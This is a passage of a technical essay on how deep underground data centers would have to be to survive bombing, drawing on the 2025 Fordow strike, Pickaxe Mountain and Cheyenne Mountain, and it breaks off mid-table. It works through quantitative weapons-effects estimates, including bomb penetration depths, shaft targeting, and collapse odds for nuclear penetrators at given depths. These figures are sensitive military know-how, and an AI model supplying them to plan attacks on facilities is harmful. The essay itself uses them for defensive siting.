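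## Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain as tests of deep burial

By the rule for cover above, a reinforced room in medium-strength rock needs about 50 meters of rock to survive one GBU-57 and about 80 meters to survive three in the same hole. Two Iranian sites, Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain, probably have at least that much. Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. It holds centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at around a thousand turns a second to concentrate the isotope used in reactor fuel and bombs. The United States dropped twelve GBU-57s on it in June 2025. Pickaxe Mountain is a newer tunnel complex 2 kilometers south of Iran's larger enrichment plant at Natanz, and no bomb is known to have hit it.

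### The strike of June 2025

Seven American B-2 stealth bombers attacked Iran early on June 22, local time, in Operation Midnight Hammer. Six of them dropped twelve GBU-57s on Fordow and the seventh dropped two on Natanz, according to Forecast International's *With GBU-57s, U.S. Finally Deploys Weapon* (2025). A submarine also fired more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan, where tunnels probably hold much of Iran's highly enriched uranium. Several hit the tunnel entrances, according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*.

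General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the Fordow attack at a Pentagon briefing four days later. Planners had picked two ventilation shafts and assigned six bombs to each. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete in the days before the attack, so the first bomb at each had to knock off the cap. The next four were to fly down the open shaft at more than 1,000 feet (305 meters) per second and explode inside the complex. The sixth was a spare in case an aircraft or a bomb failed. Caine said every bomb went where the planners intended, and the blast through the open tunnels did most of the damage.

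The caps had little chance of stopping a GBU-57. The bomb can penetrate nearly 8 meters into ordinary reinforced concrete, according to Young's equation, and concrete only a few days old has roughly half its final strength. Caine said the planners knew the caps' dimensions, but he did not give them.

Satellite photographs from after the strike show six holes in the ridge, in two groups of three. Michigan Public suggests that the bombs fell in pairs, the first cracking the rock so that the second could go deeper, and CSIS describes the attack the same way. This is hard to reconcile with Caine's account of four bombs dropped one after another down a single shaft. In both versions, though, the attackers aimed at holes Iran had already made in the mountain.

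### Why Fordow does not prove that bombs can cut through 80 meters of rock

Scientific American puts Fordow under 260 to 300 feet of rock, or about 80 to 90 meters. The highest published penetration figure for the GBU-57, a doubtful 200 feet (60 meters), would still leave a single bomb 20 to 30 meters short. TWZ's *Massive Ordnance Penetrator Bunker Buster Grows More Potent* reproduces a graphic from early in the program that gives only 60 feet. The two figures may differ because someone confused feet with meters, though the bomb may also have improved.

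If the shafts had not existed and six bombs had landed in one hole in medium-strength rock, the last would have exploded about 50 or 60 meters above the halls, because by the earlier estimate a bomb can travel only about 32 meters even through rubble. By Zhou's formula for ground shock, the rock at the roof would then have moved at between 0.55 and 0.75 meters per second, which is fast enough to shake stones loose from bare rock but too slow to crack a lining or collapse the hall.

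The strike's vibration alone might have ruined the plant. A centrifuge rotor spins very close to its casing, and if shaking makes the two touch, the rotor can shatter and damage nearby centrifuges. Just after the strike, Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, cited this sensitivity to vibration when he said he expected very significant damage. Wrecked centrifuges therefore don't prove that a bomb reached the halls or that the roof fell.

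Caine told the briefing that analysts at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had studied Fordow for 15 years. The planners then directed the entire attack there at two shafts. They used no GBU-57s at Isfahan, and CNN reported that Caine had told senators the site was too deep for the bombs to be effective.

Dropping bombs down a shaft requires high accuracy. If the opening was 4 meters across, each bomb would have needed a circular error probable of about 1.2 meters for even odds that all four went in. The first bomb may have widened the opening, which would have made it easier for the rest to enter. No independent evidence shows how many entered the shaft or how far down they exploded.

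### The competing damage assessments

President Trump announced on the night of the strike that the enrichment sites were "completely and totally obliterated." Two days later, news organizations reported a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The agency estimated that the strike had set Iran's program back only a few months, and that the bombs had sealed entrances without collapsing the underground rooms. CIA director John Ratcliffe replied that the attack had destroyed several key facilities, which would take Iran years to rebuild. In early July the Pentagon put the delay at up to two years, a figure that Grey Dynamics' *GBU-57 Bunker Buster* repeats. Grossi said that Fordow's centrifuges were no longer working but that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

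These assessments conflict less than they seem to. If Iran lost every centrifuge at Fordow but still had spare machines and uranium elsewhere, the plant would be finished but the program only briefly delayed. A room can also stay standing when the equipment inside it no longer works. Estimates of the delay are little help to a designer who wants to know how the rock performed, because they depend mostly on what Iran kept at other sites.

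The best evidence would be an inspection of the halls, but Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and no inspector has publicly described them since. Satellite images from the first week after the strike showed excavators and a new track near the shafts. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear sites, reported that by May 2026 earth completely covered the tunnel entrances at both Fordow and Isfahan (quoted in Trevithick, 2026, *Trump’s Threat To Strike Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain Bunker’s “Front Door”*). The buried entrances suggest that Fordow is not in use, but they don't show what condition its roof is in.

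Iran presumably knows more, and it has kept digging into mountains. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, reports that work began in December 2025 on another deep site near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. The site had at least four active tunnel entrances by November 24, 2026. An analyst quoted in the article thinks it could be a missile base. Whatever the site is for, Iran evidently still sees some value in deep rock after the strike on Fordow.

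### Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain has two separate tunnel networks, one from about 2007 and a larger one that Iran started around 2020. The newer network has two entrances on the west side and two on the east. Iran announced it as a place to assemble centrifuges after suspected Israeli sabotage wrecked a workshop at Natanz. It may be big enough for an enrichment plant. *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's secretive facility* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Israel believes Iran has already moved uranium and advanced centrifuges there. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute the claim about centrifuges. It doubts the site can enrich uranium yet, because it saw a lot of construction and little other traffic.

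The United States did not strike Pickaxe Mountain in June 2025 or in the campaign that it and Israel began on February 28, 2026. Trump has threatened it repeatedly since July. On November 26 he said that if the United States attacked Iran again, "we will definitely hit Pickaxe Mountain." Cook's report the next day mentions no strike on it.

The lack of a strike on Pickaxe Mountain is weak evidence about the strength of its rock. The mountain may be too strong to attack successfully, but David Albright, who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, wrote in July that he had been told the site was spared because it held nothing valuable enough to attack. Both explanations may be true.

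### How much rock covers the halls

Published estimates of the cover range from about 80 to 145 meters. Nobody outside Iran has measured it, so analysts estimate it with two indirect methods.

One can estimate the rock cover from satellite data by subtracting the elevation of each portal from that of the summit. The difference is the cover over a level tunnel that ends directly below the summit. This estimate tends to be too high. If the slope drops one meter for every three meters of distance, a hall 60 meters to one side of the summit has 20 meters less rock above it. The height of the hall also reduces the cover. Tunnels often climb gently from the portal so that water drains out, which removes a few more meters, although a tunnel that slopes down gains cover.

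The other method starts from the spoil, the broken rock that crews haul out and dump nearby. Analysts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies used spoil heaps and other satellite data to give the Associated Press a depth estimate of 80 to 100 meters in 2023. The size of the heaps is a reasonable guide to the size of the rooms. A kilometer of tunnel 8 meters wide and 8 meters high produces 64,000 cubic meters of solid rock, which swells to around 100,000 cubic meters when broken. But as CSIS points out, a tunnel yields the same amount of spoil whether it runs up, down or level, so any estimate of the cover must also use the elevations or a guess about the layout.

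Scientific American's figure of 5,275 feet (1,608 meters) for Pickaxe Mountain matches the summit's height above sea level and appears not to be the thickness of rock above the underground rooms. That much rock would be more than ten times the highest serious estimate.

By the rough formulas used earlier, the halls probably survive whether they are 80 or 145 meters deep. The table shows how fast the ground moves at the roof, in medium-strength rock, for bombs that hit at 500 meters per second.

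| Cover | One GBU-57 | Six GBU-57s in one hole |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.74 m/s |
| 100 m | 0.28 m/s | 0.44 m/s |
| 145 m | 0.15 m/s | 0.20 m/s |

Speeds above about 0.3 meters per second can bring down loose rock, but none of the estimated speeds would crack a lining. The extra cover mainly protects against errors in the estimate. If six bombs went 50% deeper than predicted, the speed under 80 meters of rock would rise to about 1.4 meters per second, which could crack a lining but probably would not bring down a well-bolted roof. Under 145 meters, the speed would still be below 0.3 meters per second.

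Sources also disagree about whether the rock is granite, as CSIS and Cook say, or andesite, a volcanic rock. Both can be very strong. By Young's equation, a single GBU-57 would penetrate about 6 meters into strong, unbroken granite and between 8 and 9 meters into strong andesite with a moderate number of cracks. That difference hardly matters under 80 meters of rock. The joints, or natural fractures, could matter much more, but satellites can't map them inside the mountain.

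### Stronger portals

Iran's recent work at Pickaxe Mountain has concentrated on the entrances. Between June and September 2025, Iran finished a fence around the whole site, extended several entrances and fitted them with doors. *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain* (Taddonio, 2025) reports that a joint investigation by the *Washington Post* and the television program *Frontline* found two fortified entrances and signs of further tunneling that autumn.

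CSIS followed the site from 2020 to August 2026 with satellite radar, which works at night and through cloud, and with ordinary photographs. Heavy digging lasted until April 2024, followed by a quieter period. From January 2026 the radar picked up more activity on the roads than at any earlier time. The photographs show new concrete on the roads and around the portals. The south and east portals were much more heavily built up in July 2026 than in September 2025. Crews were also flattening and removing the spoil heaps, which usually happens when a project moves from excavation to fitting out the rooms.

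The entrance tunnels have a U-shaped bend, which prevents a missile from flying straight through and weakens a blast before it reaches the rooms. After the war began in February, Iran also piled earth in the two eastern entrances of the newer network. The piles left gaps, but they would have stopped most vehicles until heavy machinery cleared a path. Iran had not done this at the western entrances by May, and satellite images from June show dump trucks using one of them.

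So much effort at the portals is understandable after Isfahan, where the United States collapsed the entrances with cruise missiles and has since kept watch, ready to hit anyone who tries to dig them out. CSIS thinks the Pentagon might prefer the same approach at Pickaxe Mountain. Trevithick also describes using GBU-57s to hit the access tunnels where they run close enough to the surface, which requires knowing where the tunnels go. Fuzes that detect open space can compensate for some uncertainty about depth by setting off the bomb when it breaks into a tunnel, but the bomb still has to land above one.

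The Pentagon's 2027 budget proposal also includes work on winged 2,000-pound glide bombs that could attack bunkers from the side, either by striking a hillside almost horizontally or by skipping into a tunnel mouth. A hall with 100 meters of rock overhead may have only a few meters of rock beside its entrance.

### How many bombs the attacker has

Forecast International counts 20 GBU-57s in the American inventory in 2015 and guesses that fewer than six remained after the strike. National Security Journal quotes a CSIS expert who also thought about 20 were available just before the strike. The strike used 14, which would leave six out of 20, so these guesses may all be based on the same old count. The real number is secret. The United States could have bought more after 2015, and the 2026 campaign may have used some. Boeing, the manufacturer, was reportedly expanding its production capacity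 for the bomb in 2024, and CSIS says the United States is now trying to rebuild its stock.

The number of aircraft also limits such attacks, because only the B-2 is set up to drop the GBU-57 in combat and each carries two, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). At six bombs per shaft, each shaft took three bombers, and a force with 20 bombs could have hit only three shafts this way. Midnight Hammer used 125 aircraft, including fighters and tankers. *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) reviewed American weapons stocks in November and found a few types critically short.

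An owner shouldn't rely on that shortage for the life of a building. Park (2026) argues in *Bunker Busters* that these weapons have moved from niche to mainstream because America's adversaries have buried so much. More demand usually brings more production, and a data center designed in 2026 might still be running in the 2040s.

*Defense Threat Reduction Agency Tests Massive Ordnance Penetrator at White Sands* (DVIDS, 2015) shows a crew at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico unloading a GBU-57 for a static test, in which the bomb explodes in place instead of falling from an aircraft. Such a test measures the effects of the explosion but provides no evidence about penetration. *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* (Trevithick, 2026) reports renewed activity at the range in September 2026, including an urgent contract for a classified live-fire test at tunnels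 in granite, and connects the test with Pickaxe Mountain. The results are unlikely to become public, so the attacker may soon know much more about granite than the designers of civilian sites do.

### What comes after the GBU-57

The Air Force is developing a replacement, the GBU-76 Next Generation Penetrator, and expects to build prototypes through fiscal year 2028. Asia Times lists requirements from a 2024 Air Force notice, including a warhead under 9,900 kilograms, accuracy within 2.2 meters and possibly a motor that would let the aircraft release the bomb from farther away.

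If the GBU-76 weighed 9,900 kilograms in all and had the same width and impact speed as the GBU-57, its lower weight would make it penetrate about a fifth less deeply. A narrower body would make up the loss. A motor that also raised the impact speed from 500 to 700 meters per second would add roughly 40 percent to the depth, provided the case survived. For a bomb with the GBU-57's mass and width, that would increase the depth of a single hit in medium-strength rock from 8 to 11 meters.

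Better accuracy may matter more. If the circular error probable fell from 3 meters to 2.2, a second bomb's chance of landing where the first had already broken the rock would rise from about 75 percent to about 92 percent. A more accurate bomb is also more likely to hit a shaft.

*Pentagon looks to reinvent the bunker-buster bomb* (Peck, 2026) describes the more radical idea of manipulating shock waves instead of building ever larger bombs. If it worked, an explosion could damage a room from farther away, and this damage distance is the larger term in the rule for cover against a single hit. If the GBU-57's damage distance doubled from 25 to 50 meters, the cover needed would rise from 50 meters to nearly 90 against one hit, and from 80 to nearly 120 against three. This is still research, but it is a reason to choose the deeper of two sites when the price is similar.

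### From centrifuge halls to data halls

Iran designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges. If each used a few hundred watts, including pumps and ventilation, the plant would need around one megawatt. That is close to the supply at Pionen and about a thousandth of what a gigawatt AI campus uses. Even for this small load, Fordow needed ventilation shafts, and the attackers aimed at them. The same rock over a data center would resist a bomb just as well, but the data center would need far larger openings, or many more of them, to remove heat and bring in power.

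One advantage of having more openings is that an attacker who needs six heavy bombs for each shaft will run short if there are ten shafts. But this helps only if the site can keep running after losing several of them. It also doesn't help much against cheaper weapons, because the equipment at the top of a cooling shaft is far easier to break than the rock around it.

Natanz is the closest parallel to this problem. On June 13, 2025, nine days before the American bombs fell, Israel destroyed the plant's electrical substation, main power building and backup generators, all above ground. At first the IAEA saw no sign of a direct hit on the underground halls, but Grossi thought the sudden loss of power had very likely severely damaged or destroyed the centrifuges. The agency later found signs of direct hits on the halls, so the damage from the power loss can't be separated from the damage from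 the hits. Servers usually survive a power cut, but they stop computing at once unless batteries and generators take over. If they keep running without cooling, an AI hall overheats within minutes.

Servers would withstand the shaking better than centrifuges, because racks can stand on springs or rubber mounts, while a centrifuge's spinning rotor has almost no room to move.

Iran could also seal its own tunnel entrances, because stored uranium needs no electricity and can lie behind a collapsed tunnel for years. A data center that keeps backup copies on tape or switched-off disks could be sealed in a similar way, as long as damp and groundwater stay out, and deep rock suits it very well. A data center that runs banking systems or trains AI models can't fill its entrances with earth before an attack and wait for the war to end. Repair crews would have to reach the portals, possibly while drones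 watched them, as at Isfahan.

A data center's layout would also be hard to keep secret. CSIS infers from the precision of the strikes on Fordow that the attackers knew the layout in detail and may have had blueprints. Hundreds of contractors have the drawings for a commercial site, and permits often show the generators and air intakes. Its owner should assume that an attacker knows where every shaft reaches the surface.

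The depth a data center needs also depends on who might attack it. Iran has no known equivalent of the GBU-57, so 50 meters of sound rock would protect a hall in Fujairah from Iranian missiles coming through the roof, and digging to 100 meters to match Pickaxe Mountain would add little protection. The money would be better spent on protecting the portals, shafts and substations, which an Iranian drone can reach.

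## Cheyenne Mountain and protection against nuclear weapons

No non-nuclear bomb in service is likely to wreck a hall under 100 meters of sound rock. The military command post at Cheyenne Mountain, near Colorado Springs, has about 600 meters of rock above it because its builders were planning for nuclear war. The United States built it for NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for bombers and missiles approaching North America. It has housed computers since the 1960s, so it is one of the closest military equivalents of an underground data center.

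### The layout of Cheyenne Mountain

Crews excavated the complex from May 1961 to May 1964. *Methods And Costs Of Constructing The Underground Facility* (Howes, 1966) describes controlled blasting that left smooth walls and avoided shattering the rock behind them. Crews then secured the rock with bolts, wire mesh and concrete linings. A fault in the roof where two tunnels cross needed a concrete dome that cost $2.7 million. The whole complex cost $142.4 million, about $1.1 billion in 2018 dollars. The U.S. Space Force's *Cheyenne Mountain Space Force Station* dates full operation to February 6, 1967, though NORAD had moved its operations center into the complex in 1966.

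C&E Museum's *Pinetree Line Miscellaneous* describes three parallel halls, each 179 meters long, 14 meters wide and 18 meters high, which cross four narrower ones. Together they have about 10,000 square meters of floor. Fifteen steel buildings stand inside, most three stories tall, and none touches the rock walls or roof.

According to most accounts, the halls lie under 2,000 feet (610 meters) of granite. In *Airmen operate America's Fortress*, Chavana describes the site as 2,000 feet "within" the mountain, which could also mean a horizontal distance. The figure is probably a round number for the granite at its thickest.

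The access tunnel runs through the mountain and is open at both ends. The blast doors are in its side, about 540 meters from the north portal, so a blast wave that enters one end can pass the doors and leave through the other end. The doors open outward, so the passing pressure pushes them shut. In a dead-end tunnel, the wave would hit a door head-on and reflect, which could multiply the pressure on the door by about seven at the blast levels expected here.

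The two main doors are each about a meter thick and weigh 23 or 25 US tons, depending on the source. Lee's *Blast Doors* gives a closing time of 20 seconds with hydraulics and 40 seconds by hand. A strong blast wave would travel from the portal to the doors in less than a second, so the crew has to close them when it receives warning of an attack. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves enough time if the warning system works.

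Blast valves let air ducts stay open until the blast arrives. In a common type, the blast pressure pushes a disc against its seat within milliseconds, and a spring reopens it afterward. Some pressure gets past before the disc closes, so designers usually put a chamber behind the valve where the leaked air can expand before it reaches fans and filters.

The buildings stand on more than 1,300 steel springs and sit 18 inches (46 centimeters) from the rock, according to Roughton's *Beyond the Blast Doors*. Each spring is about 1.2 meters long and can carry up to 29.5 tonnes, according to Brookings' *Construction of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) (Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado)*. Flexible joints link the buildings so that each can move separately.

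Six diesel generators originally supplied a total of 5.7 megawatts, and reservoirs in the rock hold water for drinking and cooling. The complex can therefore run for a time with its doors closed, but those generators supplied less than a hundredth of the power a gigawatt AI campus needs.

A nuclear explosion also produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that can destroy electronics. If the bomb explodes high above the atmosphere, the pulse can reach across a continent even though no blast reaches the ground. Granite weakens the pulse, and the steel buildings block much of what remains. But any metal cable or pipe can carry the pulse inside, so each needs a filter, a surge arrester or a good electrical bond to the steel where it enters. Glass fiber doesn't conduct electricity, which makes a data center's communications easier to protect than its power supply.

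### What the builders expected, and how accuracy changed it

*Defense Infrastructure* (2007), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, says the Pentagon built the complex to withstand a "multimegaton-yield-weapon strike", a description that gives no distance. A widely repeated version specifies a 30-megaton explosion 1.2 miles (1.9 kilometers) away. A standard formula for nuclear blast gives a pressure of about 3,100 kPa (450 pounds per square inch) at that distance. This is more than four times the pressure the Atlas-F silos had to survive, but a heavy steel door can plausibly resist it.

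That distance suited the missiles of the time. Early Soviet intercontinental missiles had a circular error probable (CEP) of roughly 2 kilometers or more. With a CEP of 2 kilometers, a missile has a 4 percent chance of landing within 500 meters of the portal it is aimed at. By the 1980s, the best Soviet missiles had a CEP of a few hundred meters. With a CEP of 250 meters, the chance rises to 94 percent.

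Some versions of the Soviet R-36 missile carried a single warhead of 18 to 25 megatons. A warhead of that size exploding on the ground digs a crater roughly 300 meters in radius, even in hard rock. A hit near a portal would remove or bury the entrance, and the Soviet Union had enough warheads to aim several at each entrance. The halls might survive, but the people inside would have no road out, and their antennas and cables would probably be destroyed.

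iNFOnews reports that a journalist asked Steve Rose, the base's deputy director, whether more powerful modern warheads could defeat the mountain. He replied, "I don't think we would be open if it was." That is poor evidence of strength, because a base can stay open for many other reasons.

### Why routine operations moved out

NORAD kept its main operations in the mountain for about two decades after Soviet missiles became accurate enough to threaten the entrances, and it moved them out for other reasons. In exercises in 2005, the commander tried to direct operations from both the mountain and nearby Peterson Air Force Base, and found that the distance between them slowed urgent decisions. Defense officials also judged the risk of a missile strike low.

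In July 2006 the commander announced that the main functions would move to Peterson and projected savings of $150 million to $200 million a year. GAO found no documents to support this estimate. According to The Gazette, a Colorado Springs newspaper, GAO's 2008 review put the cost of the move at $71.8 million, which was $51 million more than staying. The Pentagon conceded that the mountain gave better protection against some threats but considered those threats unlikely.

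The plan moved people to a new command center at Peterson but left the core servers in the mountain and sent their data to the center, because an internal study had concluded that building the same capabilities at Peterson would cost too much. A data center operator could likewise keep only the machines under rock, provided the communication lines survive.

The main command center moved out of the mountain in 2008. The mountain is now the alternate command center and a training site, and houses more than a dozen defense agencies. Interest in it revived partly because of concern about electromagnetic pulses. In 2015 NORAD's commander cited the mountain's resistance to these pulses when announcing a $700 million contract for work there and at two other bases.

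### Why a buried explosion shakes the ground harder

When a nuclear weapon explodes in the air, its heat and X-rays go mostly into the air around it. The resulting blast wave strikes the ground, but nearly all of its energy reflects because rock is about 2,000 times as dense as air. A bomb touching the surface transfers somewhat more energy to the ground. It vaporizes a thin layer of rock, and the recoil sends a shock downward, but most of the hot gas escapes upward.

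When a bomb explodes a few meters underground, its gas has to push the surrounding rock aside before it can escape, which produces a much stronger shock in the ground than a surface explosion does. The National Research Council calculated that a 300-kiloton weapon exploding 3 meters underground shakes deep rock about as hard as a 6-megaton weapon, with 20 times the yield, exploding on the surface. This factor could be anywhere from 15 to 25, mainly because the effect of the surface explosion depends on local conditions.

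Going deeper than 3 meters adds less. For a 300-kiloton weapon, the gain levels off at about 50 times, at a depth of around 15 meters. Because the reach of ground shock grows roughly with the cube root of energy, increasing the gain from 20 to 50 extends that reach by only about a third. A weapon designer can therefore accept a depth of 3 meters and avoid the greater risk of the bomb breaking as it goes deeper.

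Three meters underground is far too shallow to contain the explosion. A 300-kiloton bomb would have to explode about 800 meters down, in a carefully plugged hole, to keep its radioactive material underground. Any real attack would spread fallout around the site, which might keep repair crews from working at the portals for days or weeks.

### The National Academies' depths and yields

The National Research Council concluded in 2005 that a 300-kiloton nuclear penetrator has a high probability of destroying a tunnel complex in granite down to a depth of about 200 meters, and a 1-megaton penetrator down to 300 meters. An accurate weapon of less than 10 kilotons can do the same down to 85 meters.

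These three figures are consistent. Multiplying the yield by 3.3 should increase the depth by a factor of 1.5, from 200 meters to 300. Reducing the yield from 300 kilotons to 10 should cut the depth to about a third, or 65 to 80 meters. Burying the bomb 3 meters down increases the depth a little more for a small bomb.

Other figures in the study agree less well. Its detailed chapter gives both 225 and 250 meters for the same 300-kiloton penetrator, compared with 200 in the conclusions. The chapter's list of depths at which different weapons produce a given level of shock also implies that burying a 300-kiloton burst gives a gain of 21 to 35 times over a surface burst, depending on the measure of shock, rather than 15 to 25. Because depth varies with the cube root of the gain, the depths still agree to within about 20 percent.

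The council wrote from the attacker's side, and the depths it emphasizes are those at which destruction is nearly certain. A designer needs the much greater depth at which survival is nearly certain. For the 300-kiloton penetrator, the chance of collapse is 95 percent at 250 meters and about even at 350 to 400 meters. Most of that difference in depth must come from uncertainty about the shock and the strength of the tunnel, because aiming error is too small to explain it. With the assumed CEP of 10 meters, almost every weapon lands within about 20 meters of its aim point. If the odds change at the same rate at greater depths, the chance of collapse falls to 5 percent at about 600 meters.

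The table applies this reasoning to other weapons. The 95 percent column and the even-chance depths for 1 megaton on the surface and 300 kilotons underground come from the council. The other depths are estimates based on cube-root scaling and the same spread of odds.

| Weapon | 95% chance of collapse | Even chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilotons, 3 m underground | 85 m | 125 m | 200 m |
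| 1 megaton on the surface | 125 m | 190 m | 290 m |
| 300 kilotons, 3 m underground | 200–250 m | 390 m | 600 m |
| 1 megaton, 3 m underground | 300 m | 580 m | 900 m |

All the depths are for tunnels 10 to 20 meters wide, with modest linings, in competent granite. The evidence for them is thin. It comes from eight underground nuclear tests, only two of which, Hard Hat in 1962 and Pile Driver in 1966, were dedicated experiments on structures in granite. In those two tests, every structure in an excavation 5 meters wide or more collapsed completely. This gives a designer who expects a nuclear attack a good reason to build many narrow halls instead of a few wide ones. Some very strong tunnels survived three or four times the stress that wrecked ordinary ones.

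### Raven Rock and the command center under Washington

Raven Rock, in southern Pennsylvania near the Maryland border, is older and shallower than Cheyenne Mountain. The United States built it between 1951 and 1953 as a backup Pentagon, under roughly 200 meters of rock. The Soviet Union then had fission bombs of a few tens of kilotons, and a 40-kiloton bomb exploded on the surface has an even chance of collapsing a tunnel only 65 meters down. In 1955 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of more than a megaton. If Raven Rock's hard volcanic rock behaves like granite, a direct hit with a 1-megaton bomb exploded on the surface would have a somewhat less than even chance of collapsing its halls, and a 300-kiloton bomb that penetrated the ground before exploding would almost certainly collapse them.

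Cheyenne Mountain's extra 400 meters greatly reduce the chance that its halls would collapse. A 300-kiloton penetrator directly above the halls would have about a 5 percent chance of collapsing them, and a 25-megaton warhead on the surface would have about a one-in-three chance.

In the early 1960s the Pentagon proposed an even deeper bunker, the Deep Underground Command Center. It would have been 3,500 feet (1,067 meters) below Washington, close enough for the president to reach after a warning. It was meant to keep the president alive long enough to find out whether an attack was real before deciding how to respond. The planners expected it to survive several direct hits of 300 megatons, each six times as powerful as the largest bomb ever exploded.

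By the council's figures, a 300-megaton surface burst would have a 50 percent chance of collapsing an ordinary tunnel about 1,250 meters deep, so the planners must have counted on small, heavily lined rooms or on more favorable rock. Their planned depth would have been enough against a 50-megaton bomb about 95 percent of the time.

The United States never built the center. The main alternative was to keep the president moving by plane, train or ship, and the country came to rely on flying command posts. NORAD's commander also had a mobile command center in Wyoming when GAO reported in 2007.

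### The B61-11 and its successors

The United States has had penetrating nuclear bombs since 1952. The current one, the B61-11, entered service in the late 1990s and replaced the B53, which had a yield of about 9 megatons. A 9-megaton explosion on the surface has an even chance of collapsing a granite tunnel about 390 meters down. A 300-kiloton explosion 3 meters underground has the same chance at that depth. Public estimates of the B61-11's yield are 300 to 400 kilotons, so if it penetrates the ground, it can collapse tunnels as deep as the B53 could with about a twenty-fifth of the yield.

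Bare, hard rock at the surface may help the defender by denying an earth-penetrating bomb part of the benefit of exploding underground. The National Research Council gives the mass of one such bomb, the B61-11, as 549 kilograms and its diameter as 34 centimeters. Its designers reused the internal parts of an existing bomb, which limit how suddenly it can stop, and tested it in hard soil and frozen soil. Even if the bomb survives hitting medium-strength rock at 245 meters per second, the impact speed intended for its canceled predecessor, Young's equation gives a depth of only about 1.2 meters.

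The Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, which the government began studying in 2003, would have put a stronger case around the B61 or the larger B83. In *"Bunker Busters"*, a report for Congress, Medalia (2005) estimates that it would have penetrated perhaps 10 meters and increased the weapon's effectiveness by a factor of 20 to 50. The B83 has a yield of about 1.2 megatons, and a blast of that size only 3 meters underground would have close to an even chance of collapsing halls as deep as those at Cheyenne Mountain. Congress stopped funding the project in 2005.

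Two newer bombs, the B61-12 and B61-13, have guided tails but no heavy penetrator case. Their reported maximum yields are 50 and 360 kilotons, respectively. A B61-13 exploding on the surface has an even chance of collapsing a tunnel about 130 meters down. If it exploded a few meters down in soft ground, that depth could approach 400 meters.

### What a given depth protects against

A hall needs the 50 to 80 meters of sound rock calculated earlier to withstand the GBU-57. At depths of about 100 meters or more, only a nuclear weapon directly threatens the rooms. Entrances, cooling equipment and power lines remain vulnerable to much smaller weapons, however deep the hall is.

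A depth of 100 meters gives little protection against a nuclear weapon aimed at the site. Any of the four weapons in the table has a better than even chance of collapsing the halls. At 200 meters, the smallest would probably fail, but the two larger penetrators would probably succeed. At 600 meters, the halls should survive a 300-kiloton underground explosion, but a 1-megaton one still has nearly an even chance of collapsing them. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes a depth of about 900 meters. A second warhead landing in the first one's crater would reduce the remaining cover.

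The underground data centers whose depths are public are much shallower than this. Even at the 67 meters quoted for Boyers, a 50-kiloton bomb exploded on the surface would have about an even chance of destroying the facility, and the limestone there may be weaker than the granite in the council's calculations.

Shallow cover is more useful if the attacker aims at something else. The National Research Council estimates that shallow buried bunkers withstand a blast pressure of 50 to 100 pounds per square inch (345 to 690 kPa). By the same blast formula as before, a 300-kiloton explosion on the ground produces the lower pressure 960 meters away and the higher one 730 meters away. With proper doors and valves, a buried data center on the edge of a city could survive a weapon that destroys the city center, although its staff, power supply and customers might not.

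### Springs for one server rack

The shock can wreck the machines in a hall even if the hall stays standing. Extending the council's curve to 600 meters below a 300-kiloton penetrator gives a peak ground speed of about 2.5 meters per second. Rock near a large conventional bomb reaches a similar speed, but moves for a much shorter time. If the rock below the penetrator reached its peak speed in a hundredth of a second and took another tenth of a second to stop, it would accelerate at about 25 times gravity (25 g) and move 14 centimeters, compared with a few millimeters for the conventional bomb.

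A common shock rating for a running server is about 6 g for 11 milliseconds. A server bolted to the floor would undergo roughly four times that acceleration. Manufacturers publish much less about how a full rack with liquid cooling responds to shock, so a designer should aim well below 6 g.

Soft springs let the floor move while the rack stays nearly still. The acceleration that then reaches the rack is at most

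a = (2πf)² · x

where f is the number of times per second that the rack would bounce on its springs, and x is how far the floor moves. With a frequency of 1.5 bounces per second and a movement of 14 centimeters, the rack feels about 1.2 g.

The council warns that estimates of ground speed can be wrong by a factor of two. If both the speed and the movement double, the springs have to allow 28 centimeters of travel and the rack is subjected to 2.5 g, still less than half the rating. The 46-centimeter gap at Cheyenne Mountain would allow that much travel.

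An AI rack weighs about 1,400 kilograms. When its springs are deflected 14 centimeters, they store 1.2 kilojoules, as much energy as the rack would gain by falling 9 centimeters. At 28 centimeters, they store nearly 5 kilojoules. Dampers have to absorb that energy, or the rack will keep bouncing. The rack's weight compresses the springs by 11 centimeters, so if the floor drops farther than that, the springs go slack unless clamps hold them at both ends.

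If each rack had its own springs, a tall, narrow rack would tend to rock, and every coolant hose and power connection would need enough slack for the full movement. Cheyenne Mountain's designers avoided these problems by putting whole buildings on springs, so most pipes and cables move with the building, and only those that leave it have to flex. The 7,000 racks of a gigawatt campus weigh nearly 10,000 tonnes. About 660 Cheyenne Mountain-type springs, each at half its maximum load, could hold just the racks, and the floors, pumps and water would need many more.

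## Heat, power, air and entrances

A rack that survives the shock on its spring mounts still needs electricity and coolant, and both depend on equipment outside the rock. The Department of the Army's *Designing Facilities to Resist Nuclear Weapon Effects* (1983), a manual for bunker engineers, counts all the electricity a facility uses as waste heat, except for the little that leaves as communication signals. A data center in a cavern that draws a gigawatt must therefore remove a gigawatt of heat continuously to keep running.

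### One gigawatt of heat

The flow of air or water that carries a given amount of heat is

flow = P / (ρ · c · ΔT)

P is the heat in watts, ρ is the density of the air or water, c is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of it by one degree Celsius, and ΔT is how much it warms as it passes through the site.

| Coolant | Warming | Flow for one gigawatt | Openings needed each way |
|---|---|---|---|
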